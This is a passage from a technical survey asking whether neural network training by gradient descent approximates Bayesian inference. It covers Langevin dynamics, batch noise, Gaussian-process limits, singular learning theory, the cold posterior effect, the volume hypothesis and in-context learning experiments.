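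T is the temperature. To see where this leads, imagine a huge population of learners, with density p(w) at each value of w. The slope carries learners downhill, in a flow equal to p times the slope of U. The kicks spread them from crowded regions into emptier ones, in a flow equal to T times the slope of p. The population stops changing when the flows cancel, so that

T × (slope of p) = −p × (slope of U)

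The solution is a density proportional to exp(−U/T). U is the negative log posterior plus a constant, so at T = 1 the density is exactly the posterior.

At other temperatures, the method samples from the posterior raised to the power 1/T and rescaled. In the example with three hypotheses, the probability of yes is 0.4 at T = 1, 0.47 at T = 1/2 and 0.61 at T = 1/4, so lowering the temperature alone can change the answer. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable hypothesis. Researchers call a version with T below 1 a cold posterior.

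Even at T = 1, a single training run produces one draw from the posterior. Four runs in ten would end with a network that answers yes, and computing the posterior predictive would require averaging the forecasts of many draws. According to Smith and Le, the chance of landing in a particular minimum is proportional to the evidence for it, which favours broad minima. They use this to explain why a single draw often does better on new data than the posterior's peak, where the loss is lowest.

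Calculating the slope from all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so in 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which estimates the slope from a small batch and still adds the artificial noise. Its samples are exact only as the steps shrink towards zero, when the weights hardly move. The batches also add noise of their own, which varies in strength with the weights. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) finds that this noise pushes the method into a biased steady state, and that the bias disappears with sufficiently large batches.

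### Noise from small batches

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has no artificial noise, but a slope estimated from a few examples differs randomly from the true one. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this accidental noise could do the same job. They assumed that it is Gaussian, that it has the same spread throughout the region the weights visit, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss there is a bowl that rises in every direction. With a constant learning rate, the weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. For one weight,

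variance = (learning rate × noise variance) / (2 × batch size × curvature)

The posterior is also Gaussian in this setting, with a variance of 1/(number of examples × curvature). The two distributions match when the learning rate is (2 × batch size)/(number of examples × noise variance). For 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.02. Engineers usually choose a learning rate for speed and accuracy, and often lower it towards the end of training, so the distributions would match only by chance.

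With more than one weight, a single learning rate generally can't match the posterior. Suppose two weights have equal curvature but noise variances of 1 and 4. By Mandt and colleagues' formula, the best single rate gives the first weight 0.4 times its posterior variance and the second 1.6 times. They show that rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise would yield exact posterior samples. But this needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

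Smith and Le looked at the overall strength of the noise, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of training examples, divided by the batch size. If the noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, this quantity would be proportional to the temperature in the Langevin equation. They predicted that the best batch size would grow in proportion to both the learning rate and the amount of data, and confirmed this on a small network that classified handwritten digits. The experiment supports the idea that noise helps networks find broad minima, but it doesn't show that their final weights follow the posterior.

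Real training breaks the assumptions. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that batch noise is generally uneven and depends on the weights and the data, so there may be no steady state of the form exp(−U/T). The weights can instead circulate around a minimum indefinitely, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026). They can also get stuck along flat directions where a Bayesian learner would not.

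The weights may never reach a steady state. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) analysed the discrete updates directly instead of approximating them as continuous motion. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the variance of the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. In vision and language models, they observed that the weights wander in these directions but stay confined in others. Finite steps can also change whether the weights settle. In the paper's one-weight example, the curvature averages 1 but varies between batches with a variance of 3.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The Langevin approximation predicts that the weight will settle into a stable spread, but under the real updates its variance grows exponentially. The approximation is still correct in the limit of infinitely small steps.

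### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists can calculate the Bayesian answer exactly for one kind of network. In a network with one layer of hidden units, the output is the sum of the units' contributions. If the weights are drawn at random from a prior, the central limit theorem implies that the distribution of this sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows. The outputs for any set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how similar the inputs are under the network's design. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal established the connection for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, and Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2018.

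Bayesian inference then becomes algebra. Suppose that, before any data arrive, the outputs for two photographs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the correct output for the first photograph is 2, the prediction for the second becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.36. These are the mean and variance of the true posterior predictive distribution, which averages over infinitely many settings of the weights, and calculating them doesn't require searching for a good setting.

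In *Lecture notes* (2026), Helias, Lindner and colleagues explain that in this limit, the network's internal representations of the data don't depend on the training targets. The correlation of 0.8 would be the same whether the task was to recognise the animal in the photographs or the time of day. But practical networks adjust their representations to the task, which is called feature learning, and many researchers consider this central to their success.

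Gradient descent also has an infinite-width limit, described by the neural tangent kernel, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. The trained network's predictions again depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, but this measure usually differs from the Bayesian network's. The two methods can therefore make different predictions even at infinite width, where both are easiest to analyse.

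Bayesian neural networks of finite width learn features. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks trained with Langevin noise on tasks such as parity, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few relevant inputs are switched on. Past a critical amount of data, the posterior changes abruptly and the weights align with the task. Their first theory, which replaced the influence of all the other hidden units with an average, roughly predicted when this would happen but greatly underestimated how much the networks then improved. A second version matched the measured errors by letting the prior variance for each input adapt to the data, so that relevant inputs could grow in importance. Feature learning is therefore an objection only to Bayesian theories that assume infinite width.

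Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, applied the same approach to an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a sequence draw information from other positions. A copy head draws it from the position just before. Copy heads are part of the circuits that language models use for in-context learning. In their simplified one-layer model with standard attention, the most probable attention pattern jumps from spreading evenly over the sequence to copying once there are about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Langevin noise and networks trained with Adam, a widely used relative of stochastic gradient descent, both made the jump where the theory predicted.

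The success with Adam shows that a Bayesian calculation can predict what ordinary training learns, at least in a small model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training samples from the posterior. The theory applies to a limit in which the posterior concentrates on one attention pattern, so sampling from the posterior and finding its peak should give the same result. For a simplified form of attention, Lavie and colleagues also counted only the Adam runs that had reached the best minimum.

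Other recent theories have a similar gap. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) predicts the representations that form under Langevin training in recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step. Bauer and colleagues describe Langevin training as a "naive approximation" of stochastic gradient descent. Helias and colleagues acknowledge that theories of the settled posterior also can't capture effects that depend on the course of training, such as the benefit of presenting easy examples first.

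### Singular learning theory

Mandt and colleagues assumed that the loss rises in every direction from its minimum. But in a real network, many changes to the weights don't affect the output. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a common type of hidden unit and halving those that lead out leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call models with this redundancy singular, and the usual formulas for large samples fail for them. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe how Bayesian inference behaves in such models.

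Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the λ of weight decay), measures how quickly the volume of weight settings with near-minimum loss shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. If the loss for a single weight is w², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 extend 0.01 to either side of the minimum. If the loss is w⁴, they extend 0.1. In general, the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains that λ is d/2 for an ordinary model with d weights. Redundancy makes it smaller. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero, is perfect if either weight is zero. Its learning coefficient is 1/2, compared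 with 1 for an ordinary model with two weights.

Watanabe's formula connects this coefficient to the posterior through the free energy of a region of weights, which is minus the logarithm of the region's total probability before rescaling. With n training examples,

free energy ≈ n × (average loss at the region's minimum) + λ × ln n

Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. Suppose two regions fit 10,000 examples equally well, and their learning coefficients are 1 and 3. Ignoring smaller terms, the first has 10,000² times as much probability as the second, or 100 million times. If the first region's average loss were higher by 0.001, the poorer fit would raise its free energy by 10 units relative to the second, but its lower coefficient would lower it by 18. With 30,000 examples, the increase would be 30 and the reduction only 21, so most of the probability would have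 moved to the more complex region. The posterior can therefore switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

Bayesian inference over a network's weights favours simple solutions even when the prior is smooth and has no built-in preference for them, because solutions that need less precise weights occupy more of the weight space. Solomonoff had to build a preference for short programs into his prior. Watanabe also proved that the learning coefficient determines how the error of Bayesian predictions on new data falls as the sample grows, so the solutions that dominate the posterior also generalise well. The theorems require a smooth loss, and the simplest versions also require a network that can represent the truth exactly.

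### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's results describe how the posterior changes as the dataset grows, whereas training changes a single set of weights over time on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues distinguish these processes in their study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. They derived learning coefficients for small networks that perform modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, and found that estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the onset of generalisation. In their account, the learning coefficient determines which solution the posterior favours, but when the network switches from memorising to generalising depends on the dynamics of training.

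*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) offers a mechanism for why gradient descent would move towards solutions with a low learning coefficient. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero whenever x or y is zero. It rises as a fourth power around the line x = 0 but only as a square around the line y = 0, so x = 0 is the more degenerate line. If a learner starts on the line y = 0, noise keeps pushing it slightly off, and each push raises the loss less when x is closer to zero. The learner therefore drifts towards x = 0 on average, with a pull that grows without limit as it gets close. Once it reaches the line x = 0, it moves along that line and never returns.

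Larsson extends this account to smooth losses generally, but hasn't proved that the learner's motion converges to the one expected from the mathematics. The analysis also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, and its smoothness requirement excludes networks built from the most popular type of unit, whose response has a sharp corner. The noise in real batches is uneven, so degenerate regions may trap the weights instead of leading them to the best solution.

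*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) deals with ordinary stochastic gradient descent more directly. It models training as a fluid seeping through porous rock, in which some places are hard to reach, because weights late in training tend to wander more slowly than Langevin noise would move them. If the weights settle locally, their distribution is the posterior with a temperature that depends on how freely they can move in that region. In small networks that separated two artificial classes of points, correcting for this made the distribution of trained networks nearly match an approximate posterior, although the comparison involved choosing a scale at which the theory fitted those networks.

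The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover Adam. Its link to the posterior is also looser than the title suggests. Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive the steady-state distribution from the loss alone, then multiply it by any prior to get a posterior. Their result therefore relates training to the likelihood, but it can't be used to identify the one fixed prior that a trained network would need to count as an exact Bayesian learner.

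## Experiments comparing trained networks with the Bayesian posterior over weights

Real training breaks the assumptions under which gradient descent would sample from the posterior, but the theory doesn't predict how much difference this makes. Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure the difference. Some have compared the functions that training finds with those that are most probable under the posterior. Others have sampled the posterior, sometimes using enormous amounts of computation, to test whether it gives better predictions than an ordinary trained network.

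### How often training finds each function

Many settings of the weights make a network give the same answers, so comparing functions is more informative than comparing weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of 100 test images. Their main experiment used handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images, and a large network could produce any of them while fitting the 10,000 training images perfectly.

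Mingard and colleagues estimated how often training finds each function by training a network with two hidden layers a million times from different random starting weights. They stopped each run once the network labelled every training image correctly, then counted how often each set of test labels came up. The Bayesian probability of a function is its share of the random weight settings that fit the training images. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they instead drew a million samples from the posterior of the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network.

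The average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the sampled functions were far more probable. Gradient descent and the Gaussian process typically gave estimates of their probability that differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Results were broadly similar for film reviews, radar measurements and images of clothing, and for several variants of gradient descent.

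Mingard and colleagues could make this comparison only for functions probable enough to appear in a sample. They used a further approximation to calculate Bayesian probabilities for functions that make many errors, and found that these probabilities fall across hundreds of orders of magnitude. But measuring how often gradient descent finds such functions would take an infeasible number of training runs, so the agreement is a conjecture for these functions.

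They attribute the agreement to an extremely lopsided posterior. If one function occupies a region of weights many orders of magnitude larger than another's, almost any search from a random start will reach it more often. They tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less lopsided, and the agreement became much weaker. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs, and gradient descent's average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The match between gradient descent and the posterior therefore depends on the data having a simple pattern that both can find.

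The Gaussian process is the weakest part of the comparison because it leaves out feature learning, and nobody sampled the posterior of the actual network. With cross-entropy loss, the method needed a second approximation and the results matched less closely, so it's hard to tell whether the discrepancies came from training or from the calculation. The Gaussian process still did better than the neural tangent kernel, even though the kernel describes gradient descent. Only 65.8% of the real training runs produced a function that was also found with the kernel.

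The remaining differences are small on a scale of 10³⁰ functions, but they matter in practice. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing batch size from 32 to 512 raised average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this increase.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior over the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled with a form of Langevin dynamics. At a temperature of 1, the average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 1/10 improved it considerably, and even at 1/10,000 the average predicted better than the single network. A network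 that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the posterior. If the true posterior favours one setting of the weights over another by 3 to 1, the odds become 9 to 1 at T = 1/2 and 59,049 to 1 at T = 1/10. This amounts to counting each training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match. At T = 1/10, the learner treats 50,000 photographs as if they were 500,000, which a Bayesian who trusts the prior and the likelihood has no reason to do. The cold posterior effect is the improvement that comes from this sharpening.

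Under log loss, the average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. A network drawn at random from the posterior should therefore do no better, on average, than the posterior predictive, which averages the forecasts of such networks. Wenzel and colleagues' trained network did better, so if their samples were accurate, ordinary training was not drawing from that posterior.

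They checked their sampler on artificial data generated from a small network's own prior, where the true posterior must be best on average. It agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more exact method, and both did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect on CIFAR-10. They then examined the prior, which was an independent Gaussian for each weight. A network with weights drawn from this prior typically put most of the photographs into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. But making the Gaussians wider or narrower didn't remove the effect either.

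### Augmentation, curated labels and priors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on nearly the same image network. Using 512 specialised processors, they drew 720 samples after discarding the early ones, which took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. At T = 1, the average of these samples had better accuracy and log loss than a single trained network, and also outperformed an average of 50 separately trained networks.

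They traced the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training photographs. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. Augmentation gives the network more varied data than the likelihood formula takes into account, so a lower temperature may partly correct for the undercount.

Data augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 was best for that network too, but they used a different sampler and a prior with one-fortieth of the variance. They also found that a wide range of prior variances worked well, so the prior is less likely to be the cause.

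Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the cause was how people had selected the data. Suppose three people label each photograph, and the dataset keeps only photographs on which all three agree. If each person would independently say "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, the probability that all three say "cat" is 0.216, and that all three say "dog" is 0.064. The odds in favour of "cat" rise from 1.5:1 to about 3.4:1, as they would at T = 1/3. Each surviving label represents three judgements, so a learner who counts it once gives it too little weight.

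Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested these explanations separately in the same year. Artificially curating a dataset could produce the cold posterior effect, but they didn't find the effect in a real curated dataset. Augmentation was sufficient but not necessary to produce it. A poor prior could also produce it without curation or augmentation. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), a 2022 study found that the effect could persist even when the likelihood accounted for augmentation properly, and another found that priors that give more probability to very large weights could reduce it.

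Cheng and colleagues' own experiments suggest that some cold posterior effects may also come from errors in the approximation, which cooling happens to offset. They left out data augmentation and compared seven approximate methods on three image collections, with up to four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The results varied greatly with the method but little with the family of prior. Methods that fit a separate Gaussian to each weight, ignoring dependence between weights, improved markedly with cooling. Methods that train several interacting networks were much less sensitive to temperature. The experiments covered only simple priors with fixed settings, so a better prior might still help.

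The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that a Bayesian version of a common method scored higher at lower temperatures on simplified Atari games.

The cold posterior effect is weak evidence against Bayesian inference as an ideal, because Bayes' rule can be relied on for good forecasts only if the prior and likelihood are reasonable. It is stronger evidence that the usual prior and loss don't describe what a network's designers believe. Izmailov and colleagues also found that accurate sampling didn't help when they added noise and other corruptions to the test photographs. The Bayesian average did worst of all the methods they compared, and under heavy corruption a single trained network beat it. Lowering the temperature improved the Bayesian average's performance on noisy images. The T = 1 posterior had an advantage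 only on test photographs like those in the training set.

### Averaging separately trained networks

A single trained network is at best one draw from the posterior, but the average prediction of many such draws would approach the posterior predictive distribution. This gives a Bayesian interpretation to deep ensembles, a common technique in which engineers train several networks from different random initial weights and average their predictions.

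Izmailov and colleagues measured how closely the averaged predictions of an ensemble of trained networks match those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact way to approximate the posterior. The ensemble came about as close as standard stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and closer than a method that fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, but its predictions still differed noticeably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The ensemble also did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on corrupted photographs, so good predictions from an ensemble don't show that it has approximated the posterior.

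Ordinary ensembles have no mechanism for spreading their members in proportion to the posterior. Each network moves towards a nearby peak, however many others have gone there. A repulsive ensemble replaces the random noise of Langevin dynamics with a push away from crowded regions, which it adds to each network's update:

change in weights = (step size) × (slope of log posterior − slope of log density of networks)

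The two slopes cancel when the density of networks is proportional to the posterior. With only a few networks, the density estimate is rough, so the result is approximate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of this general kind performed best among the Bayesian methods and often matched or outperformed an ordinary trained network. A system that relies mostly on gradient descent can thus approximate Bayesian averaging, but it needs several networks and, strictly, some way to keep them apart.

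### Drawing weights at random until they fit

Researchers can sample a posterior exactly, without a Gaussian process or a long simulation, by repeatedly drawing all of a network's weights at random and keeping only the networks that label every training example correctly. Each network kept is an exact draw from the posterior if the weights are drawn from the prior and the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. The method needs so many draws that it is practical only for tiny datasets. Random guessing would label 32 two-class examples correctly about once in four billion attempts.

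Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used this method, which they called guess and check, on a small image network with 2 to 32 training examples. The networks it found were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise well because good solutions occupy much more of the weight space than bad ones, and that gradient descent plays at most a minor part. But they rescaled the networks' weights and compared only networks with similar losses. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because most of the random networks had higher losses.

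Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make a network's outputs extreme, so the loss is already tiny once the labels are right, and training nearly stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for random networks. With standard, smaller starting weights, it averaged 96.3%. Smaller weights wouldn't help the random networks, because rescaling all the weights in a layer doesn't change any label.

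Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fit the data, and it improved nearly all of them. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling after a network classifies every example correctly, as the network becomes more confident, and training moved the boundary between the classes further from the examples. The guess-and-check likelihood is the same for every perfect fit, so neither change raises it. Part of gradient descent's advantage may therefore come from its different loss, and the experiment doesn't show how gradient descent would compare with the posterior for cross-entropy.

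Peleg and Hein's results on network size are also hard to reconcile with the idea that volume explains everything. Making the networks wider improved gradient descent but left the random networks about the same. Adding layers generally made the random networks worse and did not help gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the networks' design. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a product of weight matrices has to match an unknown matrix. They proved that guess and check gets worse with width, which makes it inferior to gradient descent in this setting. They also proved that depth helps guess and check there, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in their image networks.

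These experiments used very small datasets, and the newest results suggest that this matters. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes by restricting each weight to +1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time, rather than drawing networks at random until one fits. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how many networks have that combination. The table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images with the average accuracy from gradient descent, for the simplest of their three designs.

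| Training images | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap narrowed from 30 to 13.5 percentage points for digits and from 27 to 9 for clothing. It also narrowed in most of the other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets. In many of Yang and colleagues' examples, the typical network that fitted the data did at least as well as a carefully trained one.

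The narrowing is less impressive when measured by the ratio of errors. With 30 digit images, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600, 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracies on digits may have converged partly because both methods were approaching 100%. Mingard and colleagues also found closer agreement with more data, and the error rates they compared were nearly equal with 10,000 images, but they used a Gaussian process and a different kind of network. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

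### Regions of weight space and simple functions

For larger networks, researchers can estimate how much of the weight space behaves like a given trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and move in many random directions, recording how far they can go before the network's predictions change by a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the probability that weights drawn from the network's starting distribution would fall within that region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the probability was roughly one in a number with 360 million zeros.

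This figure is a prior probability, so on its own it doesn't count against a Bayesian account of training. Almost no random weights produce a working language model, and the posterior depends only on how the few that fit the data compare with one another. The estimate also omits distant weight settings that give identical predictions, such as those obtained by reordering the hidden units. Most random directions miss the longest, flattest parts of the region, so the uncorrected method can underestimate the region's size by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how much error remains.

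One experiment compared an image network trained normally with another trained to fit the same photographs while doing badly on a separate set. The second network generalised worse and ended in a smaller region of weight space. Its region had been the larger of the two for much of training, and became the smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit. This is consistent with the idea that poor generalisation requires a more complicated function, which takes up less of the weight space. Mingard and colleagues found the same relationship in their Gaussian process calculations. Functions with fewer test images close to a boundary between classes, a rough measure of simplicity, tended to have higher posterior probability and lower error.

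Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Batch noise is uneven, so weights within a region of weight space don't spread out as the posterior would require. They find it more plausible that training ends up in different regions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. That would explain why gradient descent and the posterior share a strong bias towards simple functions, since the bias would come from the network's design in both cases. It wouldn't explain why gradient descent does so much better than random weights on small datasets, or why batch size changes the errors it makes.

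The size of the region around a trained network is also an imperfect guide to how often training produces a given behaviour. That frequency depends on how many starting points lead to the behaviour, and a small region could attract many of them. Mingard and colleagues could count the outcomes of a million runs because their networks were small and had only 100 test images to label. Scherlis and Belrose suggest directly estimating the probability of the starting points that lead to a behaviour, which would test the volume hypothesis in networks too large to train a million times.

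## Experiments on small networks whose correct answer is known

In-context learning is easier to compare with Bayesian inference than learning in the weights is. Researchers who design a network's training tasks know the prior and the likelihood, so they can calculate the correct prediction, which is the posterior predictive given the examples in the prompt, and compare the network's output with it.

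### Why training on prediction favours the Bayesian forecast

A network can be trained to forecast each flip in a sequence from the flips before it. Each training sequence is made with one coin drawn at random from the box, which holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 625 will begin with a head, 250 from the fair coin and 375 from the biased one. In about 406 of those 625, the next flip will also be a head. The network must give the same forecast in all 625 cases because its input is the same. The forecast with the lowest average log loss is the actual frequency of heads, 406/625, or 0.65. We found this number only by counting, but it equals the posterior predictive probability. Its average loss is 0.934 bits, compared with 0.970 bits for a forecast of 0.75, the likelier coin's probability of heads.

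The same reasoning works for any input c and any forecast q:

average log loss = entropy of p(next | c) + divergence of q from p(next | c)

Here p(next | c) is the true distribution of the next observation among all the sequences that begin with c. The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Nothing the network does can change the entropy, so the lowest loss requires q = p. By the laws of probability,

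p(next | c) = sum over tasks of p(next | task, c) × p(task | c)

This is the posterior predictive, and its prior is the frequency of each task in training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a version of this proof and points out that it applies to any kind of network. The proof therefore can't show whether a particular network will reach the minimum. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* uses the equivalent result for squared error. A network's average error is the error of the Bayesian predictions, which comes from uncertainty about the task, plus the average squared gap between the network's predictions and the Bayesian ones, and training can reduce only this gap.

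This happens only if the network is large enough to represent the Bayesian forecast and gradient descent finds it. The forecast is also optimal only if each task is as common in use as it was in training. If someone puts different coins in the box, the network will keep forecasting as if the old ones were there. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* finds that, for a simplified transformer, a shift in the inputs widens the gap by an amount proportional to the size of the shift.

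### Networks trained on many tasks

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained generic networks on nine tasks from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical stimuli. They used a simple error-reducing rule, and the training signal contained no probabilities. Earlier modellers had built the probability calculations into their networks by hand, with different operations for each task. The generic networks came close to optimal on all nine tasks, which requires accounting for how uncertain the evidence is on each trial. In one task, training also reproduced a monkey's learning curve. Near-optimal performance is a fairly loose test, though, because a network could score almost as well as a Bayesian while answering differently on many individual trials.

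*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 tasks. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation from a source such as a coin of unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where the best strategy sometimes gives up a likely reward to learn more about the other machine. After training, the networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and they earned essentially the same rewards from the slot machines. Ten training runs from different starting weights diverged at first and then converged on the same behaviour.

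Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with a Bayesian's. A Bayesian predicting coin flips needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a separate network to translate an LSTM's memory into the Bayesian's, and forecasts made from the translation were almost exactly right. Translation in the other direction was less reliable. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts but may leave an LSTM in different states, so the counts alone can't determine the LSTM's memory. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that networks keep useless information about order because training doesn't reward them for discarding it.

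This is only modest evidence about mechanism. In the slot machine experiments, Mikulik and colleagues could translate even the memories of untrained networks fairly accurately, probably because a large network with random weights keeps a nearly complete record of its inputs. We may therefore be able to recover the counts from a network that doesn't use them.

The match with Bayesian behaviour also depends on what the training rewards. An agent that maximises its average reward has no aversion to risk and treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and produced agents that were sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, as people are.

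Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the Bayesian account to language models. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 predicts "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggested that models learn to do this because each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and inferring the concept helps to predict the text. Prompts differ from training documents, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly will still converge on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example contains enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the unnatural jumps.

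They tested this with artificial documents based on five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols that depend on the state. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training documents all shared one concept, or had random transitions, the networks didn't learn from prompts. They also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as we would expect from a Bayesian whose prior gives those concepts zero probability. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. Even an exact Bayesian might be somewhat sensitive to order here, because the examples in a prompt aren't independent under the training distribution, but we can't tell from accuracy scores how much of the effect this explains.

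Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). To make a "prior-data fitted network", a researcher writes a program that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from a chosen prior and generates a dataset from it. The researcher then trains a transformer by gradient descent to predict part of each dataset from the rest. After training on many such datasets, the transformer can take a real one and approximate the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution under that prior in one pass, with no further training.

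*Universal priors* (2026) tests such a network in a harder case, where the prior itself is uncertain. With only 2, 5 or 10 possible priors, the exact Bayesian estimate is easy to compute, and the transformer's estimates were very close to it. The paper measured this closeness relative to the Bayesian's regret, the extra error from not knowing which prior is correct. It tested only sets of priors for which this regret was fairly large, which makes the transformer's distance from the exact answer look smaller.

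### The task-diversity threshold

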